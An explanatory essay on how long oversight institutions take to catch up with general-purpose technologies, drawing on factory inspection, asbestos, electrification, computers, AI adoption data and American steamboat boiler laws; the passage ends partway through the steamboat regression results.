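# How fast oversight institutions adapt when a general-purpose technology arrives

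## What has to catch up, and how the delay is measured

An oversight lag is the delay between the spread of a technology and the arrival of the people and rules that limit its harms. Britain had between 3,000 and 4,000 textile mills, where children worked alongside adults, before it had a government factory inspectorate. The Factory Act of 1833 created one, with a staff of four. (History of OSH, a website on workplace safety, gives the lower count of mills and UK Parliament the higher.)

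Steam, electricity and computing each went through some version of this sequence, and artificial intelligence (AI) is going through it now. Historians, economists and lawyers disagree about how long the delay lasts, partly because they define it differently.

### General-purpose technologies and their complements

Economists call a technology that spreads through most of the economy a general-purpose technology. The term comes from a paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They argued that such a technology mostly creates opportunities, and that other people have to work out the solutions. Electric motors cut factories' energy bills a little, but the larger gain came when engineers used them to design better factories. Progress in the general technology therefore raises the return on research in every industry that uses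 it, and those industries' inventions spread its effects further.

Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw turned the idea into a test in 1998. The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, call it the most carefully developed one. It has four criteria:

- the technology has a lot of room for improvement;
- people can apply it to a broad range of uses;
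- it can go into many different products and processes;
- it works strongly together with other technologies, existing or still to come.

Many technologies meet the criteria, from the waterwheel and the railway to lasers and the internet, and so do ways of organizing work, such as the factory system. David and Wright worried that the concept was being applied too broadly, since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, later extended the criteria to six. Their additions include that the technology starts out crude and that it has no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tipped pen, a critic's example. Their short definition is a technology, or a closely related group of them, that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to many further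 inventions in the sectors using it.

Economic statistics were deliberately left out of the definition. Lasers meet all six criteria, but they fitted into existing shops, hospitals and laboratories without much upheaval. A general-purpose technology can therefore arrive without a visible jump or dip in productivity, so productivity figures alone are not enough to date its arrival.

A complement is something else a technology needs to work well or safely. Many complements are organizational. When American factories gave each machine its own electric motor in the 1920s, they could move into single-story buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. Others are harder to see. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that the potential of general-purpose technologies depends on large intangible investments, often unmeasured,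 and on rethinking how production works. Firms pay for these complements because they expect to profit from them.

Oversight complements include the trained inspector, the wiring code and the rule about who pays for an injury. With these, the person who bears the cost is often not the person who gains. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the usual pattern, in which an innovation's benefits are immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be unanticipated, delayed and spread over everyone. A mill owner who rearranges his machines keeps the savings. Nobody has a comparable reason to pay for inspecting all the mills, so inspection doesn't begin until a legislature, a court or some other form of collective action provides for it.

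This division separates two delays that people often confuse: the time firms take to reorganize around a technology, and the time society takes to oversee it. The division is imperfect, since an employer who keeps losing skilled workers to accidents has a reason to fence his machines even if no law requires it. Slow reorganization can help oversight, because officials have longer to learn before the technology is widespread.

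### Four kinds of oversight institution

A legislature gives regulators the power to write rules and inspectors the power to visit and check. The four men of 1833 had both powers and could enter mills, question workers, make regulations and impose penalties. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of law and technological change, observes that new technologies have often led governments to set up specialist agencies of this sort. The great advantage of an agency is that it can act before anyone is hurt, but it needs a statute, a budget and staff who understand the machinery, each of which takes time.

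Auditors examine a firm against stated criteria and report a conclusion. They must be independent of the firm, although the firm often pays them. They usually cannot fine anyone or close anything down, so their report has force only because investors, customers or a regulator act on it. Auditors also need others to agree on the criteria first, or they have nothing to check against.

Liability law makes people pay for harm they have caused. Negligence requires the injured person to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability does not. Courts act after the harm, and only when a victim can identify it, trace its cause and afford to sue. The prospect of paying can still make people careful beforehand.

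Of the four, liability law is unusual because it already exists when the technology arrives. Bennett Moses's earlier *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* gives the example of a killing, which is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. But old rules may not fit new conduct, and *Recurring Dilemmas* sorts the ways this can happen. It may be unclear how a rule applies, as when lawyers wondered whether data stored in a computer counted as "writing". A rule may cover conduct it was never meant for, or miss conduct it should cover. The facts that once justified a rule may also have disappeared. In other cases, no existing rule will do and the technology needs a special law. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, raise none of these problems.

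Insurers and standards bodies can both impose conditions without a statute. An insurer can charge more for a dangerous installation or refuse to cover it. Insurers prefer to base prices on records of past losses, which a new technology does not have. A standards body brings engineers, firms and sometimes officials together to agree on a technical specification. Compliance is generally voluntary until a law, a contract or an insurance policy requires it. Some of these arrangements are old. Bekar and colleagues count marine insurance among the institutions that developed alongside the three-masted sailing ship because merchants needed large sums of capital for very risky voyages.

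The four depend on each other. An inspector enforces a standard that a committee wrote, a judge asks whether the defendant followed it, and an insurer may want to see an audit before offering cover. The founding date of one institution is therefore weak evidence that a technology was effectively overseen by then.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Bennett Moses complained that people who say the law cannot keep up with technology rarely define what keeping up would mean. Measuring the lag requires choosing a start date and an end date, and there are several reasonable candidates for each.

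The delay can be measured from a technology's invention, but general-purpose technologies seldom have a clear starting date. Bekar and colleagues note that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no obvious moment in between when it became one. For electricity, some economists have emphasized the practical dynamo of 1867, while others begin the electrical era in 1894, which changes any delay measured from the start by 27 years.

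First sale is easier to date, though a legislature has little to do when a product has only a handful of buyers. Mass use tracks the number of people exposed, but someone has to decide what share of households or factories counts as mass. The last option, the first recognized harm, is the fairest starting point for judging whether officials were negligent, since they could hardly act on a danger nobody had noticed. It also leaves out everyone who was hurt before anyone noticed the danger.

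The British history of asbestos has unusually clear dates, although asbestos is not a general-purpose technology. According to The Independent, the industry began in 1879, when a Rochdale businessman spun ten tons of the mineral to insulate steam engines. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes a factory inspector, Lucy Deane, who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. *Too Little, Too Late*, a history of the British asbestos regulations, also dates the first British reference to the hazard to that year's inspection report. In 1928 the first comprehensive study of asbestos workers found the lung disease asbestosis in 80 percent of those with more than 20 years in the industry. The first regulations followed in 1931, and the government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998.

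| Clock starts | To the first regulations (1931) | To the decision to ban white asbestos (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry begins (1879) | 52 years | 119 years |
| An inspector reports injuries (1898) | 33 years | 100 years |
| First comprehensive study (1928) | 3 years | 70 years |

The same history can be measured as a lag of 3 years or of 119. A defender of the officials could say that they acted within three years of solid evidence, but a critic could answer that the evidence was late because nobody had commissioned the study, and that the warning of 1898 was reason enough to commission it.

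The stop date is just as open to choice. The date of the first rule is the easiest to find and often the least informative. The Independent describes the 1931 asbestos regulations as insufficient and unenforced, so stopping at 1931 makes the measured delay too short for most purposes. The delay can instead be measured to the first rule that is enforced, the first with a measured effect, or the point when the rules cover everyone at risk.

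Britain's factory laws show how far apart these dates can be. Parliament added inspectors in 1833 because mill owners had evaded earlier laws. By UK Parliament's account, four inspectors were far too few and evasion was still widespread, so it is debatable whether enforcement began that year. Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts* reports that the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the Act, which suggests that the law had an effect but doesn't prove it. If it did, inspection may not have been the whole reason, because the Act also made employers provide schooling for children under 13, which made them more expensive to hire. The Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)* dates broad coverage to 1878, 45 years after the first inspectors, when a new Act brought almost all manufacturing within the law. American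 steamboats present a similar choice of dates, between a federal law of 1838 and a stronger one of 1852.

The right pair of dates depends on the question. The time from mass use to first measured effect comes closest to measuring how much harm people suffered while they waited. The time from recognized harm to first enforced rule is a better measure of how quickly institutions respond once they know. Comparing one technology's lag from invention with another's lag from first harm can't show that oversight has sped up, because the two lags start from different events.

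### Where the idea comes from

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in a 1922 book. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and factories, from "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and methods people use to adjust to it. He argued that material conditions usually change first, and that a period of maladjustment follows until the adaptive culture changes too.

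Ogburn's main test was workmen's compensation, the system of near-automatic payments to workers injured on the job. He put the end of the lag at about 1915, because no American state had such a law in force before 1910 and 40 had one by 1920. He wanted the start to be when accidents had become common enough to justify a law, but there were no statistics, so he estimated the number of deaths in 1870. About 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade that year, and the death rate for such work in 1913 was roughly one per thousand. If the same rate held in 1870, about 3,500 men died that year, and Ogburn thought even half as many accidents would have been a fairly large number. He placed the change in material conditions between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

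The arithmetic is reasonable, but the start date is the year Ogburn thought the country should have acted. The sociologist C. Wright Mills later objected that cultural lag disguises judgments as statements about a sequence in time. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, which provides a less subjective start date and shortens the American lag to about 31 years. Because of the German scheme, Ogburn could also rule out the explanation that nobody had thought of the remedy. The causes he accepted included that state legislatures met only every two years, and that one class needed the law while the whole of society had to pass it.

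Ogburn was writing about institutions that respond slowly to a problem. In 1980, David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in Birmingham, described a problem that speed alone would not solve, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, when society can still control a technology, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so; by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, firms have built plants and people have arranged their lives around the product, and both will resist a change.

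Collingridge urged societies to preserve some control by keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and favoring decisions they could correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling find that the many authors who cite the dilemma seldom engage with this part of his work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that the dilemma is often milder than it sounds. When a new technology does its damage through familiar materials, such as exhaust gases whose effects chemists already understand, regulators can know a good deal about the harm early on.

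The more recent name for this worry is the pacing problem, the claim that law and regulation change more slowly than the technology they govern. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was already making this claim in 1986, and "The Pacing Problem" later became the subtitle of an essay collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Two explanations recur in this literature. The first is that lawmakers write statutes as though circumstances won't change. In 1990, for example, Congress tied a schedule of clean-air requirements to the ozone limit then in force, and the schedule stopped making sense when the Environmental Protection Agency replaced the limit in 1997. The second is that the institutions themselves may be getting slower, because agencies have to produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule.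 Some lawyers reject the premise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), for example, argues that the general tools of the common law already cover new technology.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma overlap, and Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, treats the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem with more stress on social forces. They call for different remedies, though. A legislature that worked twice as fast would help with the pacing problem but do little about the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because its members still would not know what to forbid.

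## How long firms took to reorganize around electricity, computers and AI

An American factory first ran machinery on electricity in about 1883, but there was no large gain in manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. This forty-year delay is the standard example of how slowly firms reorganize around a general-purpose technology. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. His main comparison, quoted by Pethokoukis (2023) in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, is between electricity in 1900 and computers in 1990. In 1900, about twenty years after Edison's lamp, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines. In 1990, about twenty years had passed since the first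 microprocessor.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity slowly replaced this arrangement, starting with the engine.

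At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one large motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Everything else stayed the same, including the rows of looms and the belts that needed tightening. Some owners never went further, and a shoe factory in Maine ran this way until 1962.

During the 1890s engineers began to use group drive, a system that divided machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. With group drive, a manager could shut down one department while the others ran, and could put related machines in the same room. Builders no longer had to cut holes in the floors for belts. Fire had spread through those holes, and many manufacturers who installed group drive got lower insurance premiums.

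Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. Total costs therefore fell by at most about 0.75 percent, which gave an owner little reason to scrap a working steam engine.

The larger gain came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, whereas a group motor needed only enough power for the average load, so unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. It also usually cost somewhat more to install. But it allowed owners to use single-story factories with machines arranged in the order of the work. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafting, cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been, and a fault in one motor stopped only one machine.

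In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports on using electricity to drive their machinery. Output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports probably overrepresent successes, because they came from firms that had already switched. But even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than the savings on coal.

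### Why the gain took until the 1920s

Engineers therefore knew the advantages about twenty years before most factories had them. David's main explanation was that the old plants still worked. An owner deciding whether to rebuild compares the running cost of his existing factory with the full cost of a new one, and the old factory can be cheaper for decades even when the new design is better. Devine similarly found that utilities had the most success selling to firms putting up new buildings, because few manufacturers would write off equipment early.

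The machines were another obstacle. Toolmakers had always built them with pulleys for a belt. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Group drive still had defenders in 1926, when a General Electric engineer argued that the choice between it and individual motors depended on the conditions in each plant.

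Cheap electricity also arrived late. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factory generated itself; by 1919, 57 percent ran on electricity from a utility. David and Wright date the momentum of this shift to 1914–1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms, helped by a move from municipal to state regulation.

Firms also lacked expertise. Someone had to work out the new layout separately for each kind of industry, and David thought this depended on building up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers". Utilities supplied some of the knowledge because they wanted the business. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge.

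Devine's figures show the timing:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour of labor (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per unit of capital fell for decades, including the years when owners were adding motors to steam-era plants, and then rose by about half in ten years. Motors already supplied more than half of factory drive before that rise. Their share is a poor guide to reorganization, because a motor turning an old line shaft counts the same as one mounted on a lathe (unit drive). Nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used which system. Devine inferred from engineers' debates, machine tool design and the growth of the utilities that unit drive became the most common form only after the First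 World War.

### How much of the 1920s surge was due to electricity

Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. David and Wright found that it then grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a shared cause, since inventions in a few industries would have had less widespread effects. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

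Higher wages and investment in new plants also contributed to the surge. Hourly wages in industry, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, after war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Expensive labor gave employers a reason to keep workers longer, hire more carefully and use their time better. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants during the 1920s, so many of them could adopt the new layout without scrapping anything. David and Wright attribute the surge to a combination of largely separate developments in power technology and the labor market.

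Management was changing as well. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a 1982 report by Devine, cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who connected the productivity gains with the rise of large firms run by salaried managers. Over five years in the 1920s, Henry Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors made some of this reduction possible, but Ford also bought mines and freight lines.

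These causes are hard to separate because the best evidence, the manuscript records of the Census of Manufacturing, was destroyed. According to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), this left historians with few figures on individual factories. The study fills part of the gap with state reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. Most of what economists believe about electrification still comes from industry totals, which can show that two things rose together but not easily which factories gained and why.

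British manufacturing productivity also accelerated, from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and the ratio of capital to output fell in every manufacturing group. Britain started late and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. A country that adopts a technology later can copy working designs and avoid the leader's mistakes. But British productivity never grew nearly as fast as American productivity had in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that one reason was schooling. American employers could hire high school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain was losing its apprenticeships without replacing them.

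### Computers and the missing productivity

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, put American total factor productivity growth at about 1.4 percent a year from 1929 to 1966 but only 0.04 percent from 1966 to 1989. Official estimates put it at 0.11 percent a year for private business outside farming between 1988 and 1996, when most offices had computers.

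Economists gave three main explanations. Some thought the statistics missed much of what computers did, such as letting people book a flight by telephone at any hour. Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers, or that firms had not yet spent enough on them to make much difference. David argued that the gains would come, but only after a long and expensive transition. He wrote that a technology's complements, including new regulatory frameworks, usually take decades to put in place.

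The numbers on computer use fit his argument fairly well. In 1979, office and computing machinery provided 1.5 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. Computers provided 13.8 percent by 1990 and 18.4 percent by 1992. David and Wright judged that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century, long before the gains from electricity appeared.

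Firms in the 1980s added personal computers to the mainframes they already had, much as factories had attached electric motors to their old line shafts. Employees often used the new machines as simple terminals, which wasted most of their computing power, or else to write documents and make spreadsheets. The documents looked better, but groups worked together in much the same way. David and Wright add that cheap general-purpose computers drove out specialized equipment such as dedicated word processors, which may have delayed the gains. They expected more from networks and from handheld devices such as warehouse scanners, which made firms rethink how work moved through the organization.

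American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, a little under 30 years after the microprocessor appeared in about 1970. The equivalent delay for the electric motor was about 40 years. Two cases cannot establish that delays are getting shorter, and both start dates are debatable. David and Wright thought the history of the dynamo justified patience with computers, but they warned against using it as a forecast, since the similarity in timing could be a coincidence and the course of a technology depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

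### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be an accounting problem. Statisticians record a machine purchase as an investment, but when a firm pays its own staff to retrain and redesign the work, they usually record the wages and no product, although the firm now owns something valuable. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) presents a model in which measured productivity growth is too low while firms are building these intangible assets, and too high later, when the assets help produce goods but statisticians do not count them as an input.

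A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them redesign the work around a new technology instead of making goods. Their time is worth ten units a year, so the firm builds up an asset worth 20 units, assuming for simplicity that nothing wears out. In year 4 all 100 workers make goods again, and the better organization yields four extra units, a 20 percent return on the asset.

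| Year | Workers on the redesign | Goods produced | Official productivity | Productivity with the asset counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Official productivity drops by 10 percent and then rises by almost 16 percent, which forms the J shape. Productivity stays constant when the asset is counted, because the ten workers are producing the asset in years 2 and 3, and the four extra units in year 4 are an ordinary return on it. If the redesign had earned a higher return, corrected productivity would also have risen, but by less than official productivity.

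Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data. When they counted intangible investments connected with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level. This gap had built up over many years. It means that, decades after the personal computer arrived, firms were still building intangible assets that official statistics did not fully count.

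The estimate depends on inferring investments that nobody recorded, mainly from how highly the stock market values firms compared with the assets on their books. But a high share price can also come from market power or investors' optimism. The J-curve is also hard to use during a slump, because a dip is compatible with a coming boom but doesn't predict one. A firm that wastes two years on a redesign that never works produces the same 0.90 in the table, and David had warned that a new technology draws money into unsuccessful projects like this.

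### First use across countries

Economists have also measured a much earlier stage, the adoption lag between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) found an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power, and found an average of 41 years.

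Both figures are estimates, because few countries kept a record of their first telephone or tractor. The method uses later data, such as the number of telephones or the kilowatt-hours of electricity. Use of a technology tends to grow quickly after it arrives and then more slowly, so the bend in the curve helps to date its arrival. Adopting late shifts the curve to the right, and using the technology less lowers it. Some estimates put adoption more than ten years before the invention, and others are too imprecise to use, so Fink and colleagues kept only the 57 percent of country and technology pairs that passed their tests.

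Adoption lags have become much shorter. The average was 117 years for mechanized spindles, invented in 1779, compared with 49 for electricity, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. Across all the technologies, the lag is about two-thirds shorter for a technology invented a century later. There are exceptions, such as the solar cell, which was invented in 1954 and had an average lag of 56 years. Differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries.

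The newest figures need some caution. Fink and colleagues' abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but their detailed results include only two from that period, third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, with lags of 7 and 2 years. Recent lags are also bound to look short because the data end in 2023. A network that first opened in 2009 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years, even if the last countries take longer.

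A technology can also arrive early and still be used lightly. On average, developing economies used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. The gap nearly disappeared or reversed for mobile networks, but those figures include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

All these lags measure the time until first use. They don't cover inspectors, courts or safety rules, so the fall from 117 years to 6 is not evidence that oversight has become faster.

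### AI: access, regular use and reorganization

Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached people quickly because they already had the phones and computers needed to use it. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) found that 54.6 percent of American adults under 65 had used it by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The equivalent figure for PCs was about 20 percent three years after IBM released its first personal computer.

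In the same survey, use at work was much more limited. People spent 5.7 percent of all working hours using generative AI, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. The 54.6 percent includes both people who ask a chatbot one question and people who work with it all day.

Figures for firms vary even more with the definition and the sample. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported that 20 percent of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. Among large enterprises the share was 55 percent. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI* (2026), put the share at about 70 percent, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

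Those executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80 percent of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years, although they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. These are managers' impressions, published in February 2026, and models have improved a lot since. Still, they describe a stage much like that of the factory that installed a new motor but kept its old shafts. This early stage matters for oversight because a tool can harm people as soon as they use it, whether or not any firm has reorganized.

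The closest evidence on reorganization comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson (2025) collected data with the US Census Bureau on factories' use of AI in 2017 and 2021. They found a J-curve inside individual firms, where adopting AI lowered productivity and profits in the short run, but plants that had adopted it before 2017 grew faster over time. Adopters also had more unfinished goods on the factory floor, a sign that production itself was running less smoothly, so the dip cannot be purely an accounting effect.

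The later gains apply only to the plants that survived, so they overstate what a typical adopter could expect. The data also predate ChatGPT and concern AI in industrial production, which may be harder to fit into existing work than a chatbot. Older businesses had the worst losses, and about a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured management practices, the routines a plant uses to set targets and track production.

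## Steamboat boilers: accident rates before and after inspection laws

The effects of oversight are harder to trace than productivity, because governments seldom counted accidents before they began to regulate. American steamboats are an exception. Historians have reconstructed the number of boiler explosions and the amount of traffic on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, so these figures can help show whether either law made travel safer.

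### From the first explosion to the law of 1838

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came on June 9, 1816, aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The next year Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel to study the problem. The panel could not agree on why boilers exploded, but it recommended two safety valves, one locked to prevent tampering, and testing boilers the way gun barrels were tested. The state legislature ignored the proposal, and Congress did not make boiler tests compulsory until 35 years later.

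Alabama required steamboat inspections from 1826 and several other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state. Congress had clearer authority after 1824, when the Supreme Court broke New York's steamboat monopoly in *Gibbons v. Ogden*. That year the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people. A House bill to investigate banning high-pressure boilers soon failed. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis. A bill of 1832 that would have provided federally funded inspections and made boats keep their boilers supplied with water during stops also failed.

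Congress was more willing to support research. After the Memphis disaster it told the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache heated small experimental boilers, one of them a glass cylinder, and blew up others in a quarry.

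Many steamboat men believed that boilers burst only when pressure rose suddenly. Some thought that water flashed into high-pressure vapor when it met very hot steam. The team found that adding water to such steam lowered the pressure, and that a slow rise could be just as deadly as a sudden one. This strengthened the case for testing, since an inspector can raise the pressure slowly in advance and see whether the boiler holds.

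The House refused to act until the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838. Estimates of the dead range from 81 to more than 180, which shows how rough such counts are. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) argues that fear of sudden, random death produced the law, and that Americans had not changed their minds about regulation in general.

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* followed in July. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months by an inspector whom a federal judge had appointed, and they paid five dollars a visit. The act called for a "thorough examination" but prescribed no test. It also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, though few victims sued.

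By 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had heard of inspectors who signed certificates without boarding the boat, taking the captain's word that all was well. The committee concluded that only water pressure could reveal hidden weaknesses in a boiler, but inspectors seldom if ever used it because the law didn't require it. The law's requirement that captains open the safety valve whenever they stopped may even have been dangerous, because it used up water faster, and on most boats the pumps that replaced the water stopped when the boat did.

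The committee attributed explosions partly to spray turning instantly to steam in an overheated boiler, much like the theory that the Franklin Institute had disproved. The Institute's report appeared in a journal but otherwise had a print run of only 500 copies.

### The law of 1852

The U.S. Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger steamers in August 1852. Inspectors now had to test every boiler at least once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure. High-pressure boilers had to be tested at one and a half times their working pressure, so a boiler that would run at 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165. Boats also needed pumps that could feed the boilers whether or not the boat was moving.

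The Treasury now paid inspectors' salaries, so they no longer depended on boat owners for their income. An inspector who accepted any other payment lost his post. Owners still paid 20 to 35 dollars a year, but to the customs office. If inspectors refused to approve a boat, its owner could not try another board until he had fixed the defects. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local boards and met every year to write rules.

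The law required engineers and pilots to hold a license, which inspectors could revoke for negligence or lack of skill. This was a large change, since some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. The law exempted ferries and tugs, and boats that carried no passengers stayed under the old system for many years.

The new inspection service started badly. In 1853, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported that most boats in the magazine's district had missed the March deadline and criticized the inspectors for being "too free and easy" with owners. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter to the same magazine, an engineer protested that the government had already replaced some of the best supervising inspectors with people who knew nothing about the work.

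The Treasury also backed the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which apparently did not work well. The device used a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of an overheated boiler. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, found that the Treasury had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers resented it as a threat to their control over their machinery, and their opposition ended its use by the early 1860s.

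### What happened to the explosion rate

The historian John G. Burke gave the best-known account of these laws in 1966. He wrote that the unregulated system had failed, and that the death toll forced a reluctant country to stop believing that owners' self-interest would protect the public. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, questioned whether the system had been failing. Total deaths are a poor measure of safety when traffic is growing, and travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852.

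They therefore used explosions and deaths per million person-miles, counting both passengers and crew. Earlier historians had relied on newspapers and government reports for the number of explosions, which Denault corrected and extended with directories of steamboats. He also updated other economists' estimates of the distance traveled. Their yearly figures, grouped into periods, look like this:

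| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 17 | 88 | 37.9 | 196 |
| 1830–1838 | 73 | 849 | 23.6 | 275 |
| 1839–1845 | 61 | 450 | 10.4 | 77 |
| 1846–1852 | 90 | 1,107 | 8.2 | 101 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

The explosion rate was falling well before 1852, and even before 1838. Deaths still more than doubled between 1839–1845 and 1846–1852, so Burke was right that the problem was growing in absolute terms. Deaths per mile also rose by about 30 percent between those periods, so Langlois and colleagues' description of a steadily safer system fits the explosions better than the deaths.

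They also point out that the death rate from steamboat boilers was of the same order as the death rate from cars for most of the twentieth century. This comparison makes steamboats look safer than they were, because the car figures cover every kind of accident and the steamboat figures cover only explosions. In the Senate committee's count of American steamboat accidents up to 1840, explosions caused 886 of 1,921 deaths.

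To separate the effect of the laws from the general trend, Langlois and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Their equation for explosions was:

log(explosions per million person-miles) = *a* + *b*₁ × year + *b*₂ × log(average age of the fleet) + *b*₃ × log(average load of people) + *b*₄ × law

Fleet age is a proxy for boiler age, and load is a proxy for crowding. The last variable, a dummy, is 0 before a law and 1 afterward. For the 1852 law, it changes to 1 in 1853. A second equation estimates deaths.

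The coefficient on the 1852 law was -1.049 for explosions and -1.755 for deaths. Because the outcome is a logarithm, each coefficient has to be converted into a ratio:

- For explosions, *e*^(-1.049) = 0.35. The rate after the law was 35 percent of what it would otherwise have been, a fall of 65 percent.
- For deaths, *e*^(-1.755) = 0.17, a fall of 83 percent.

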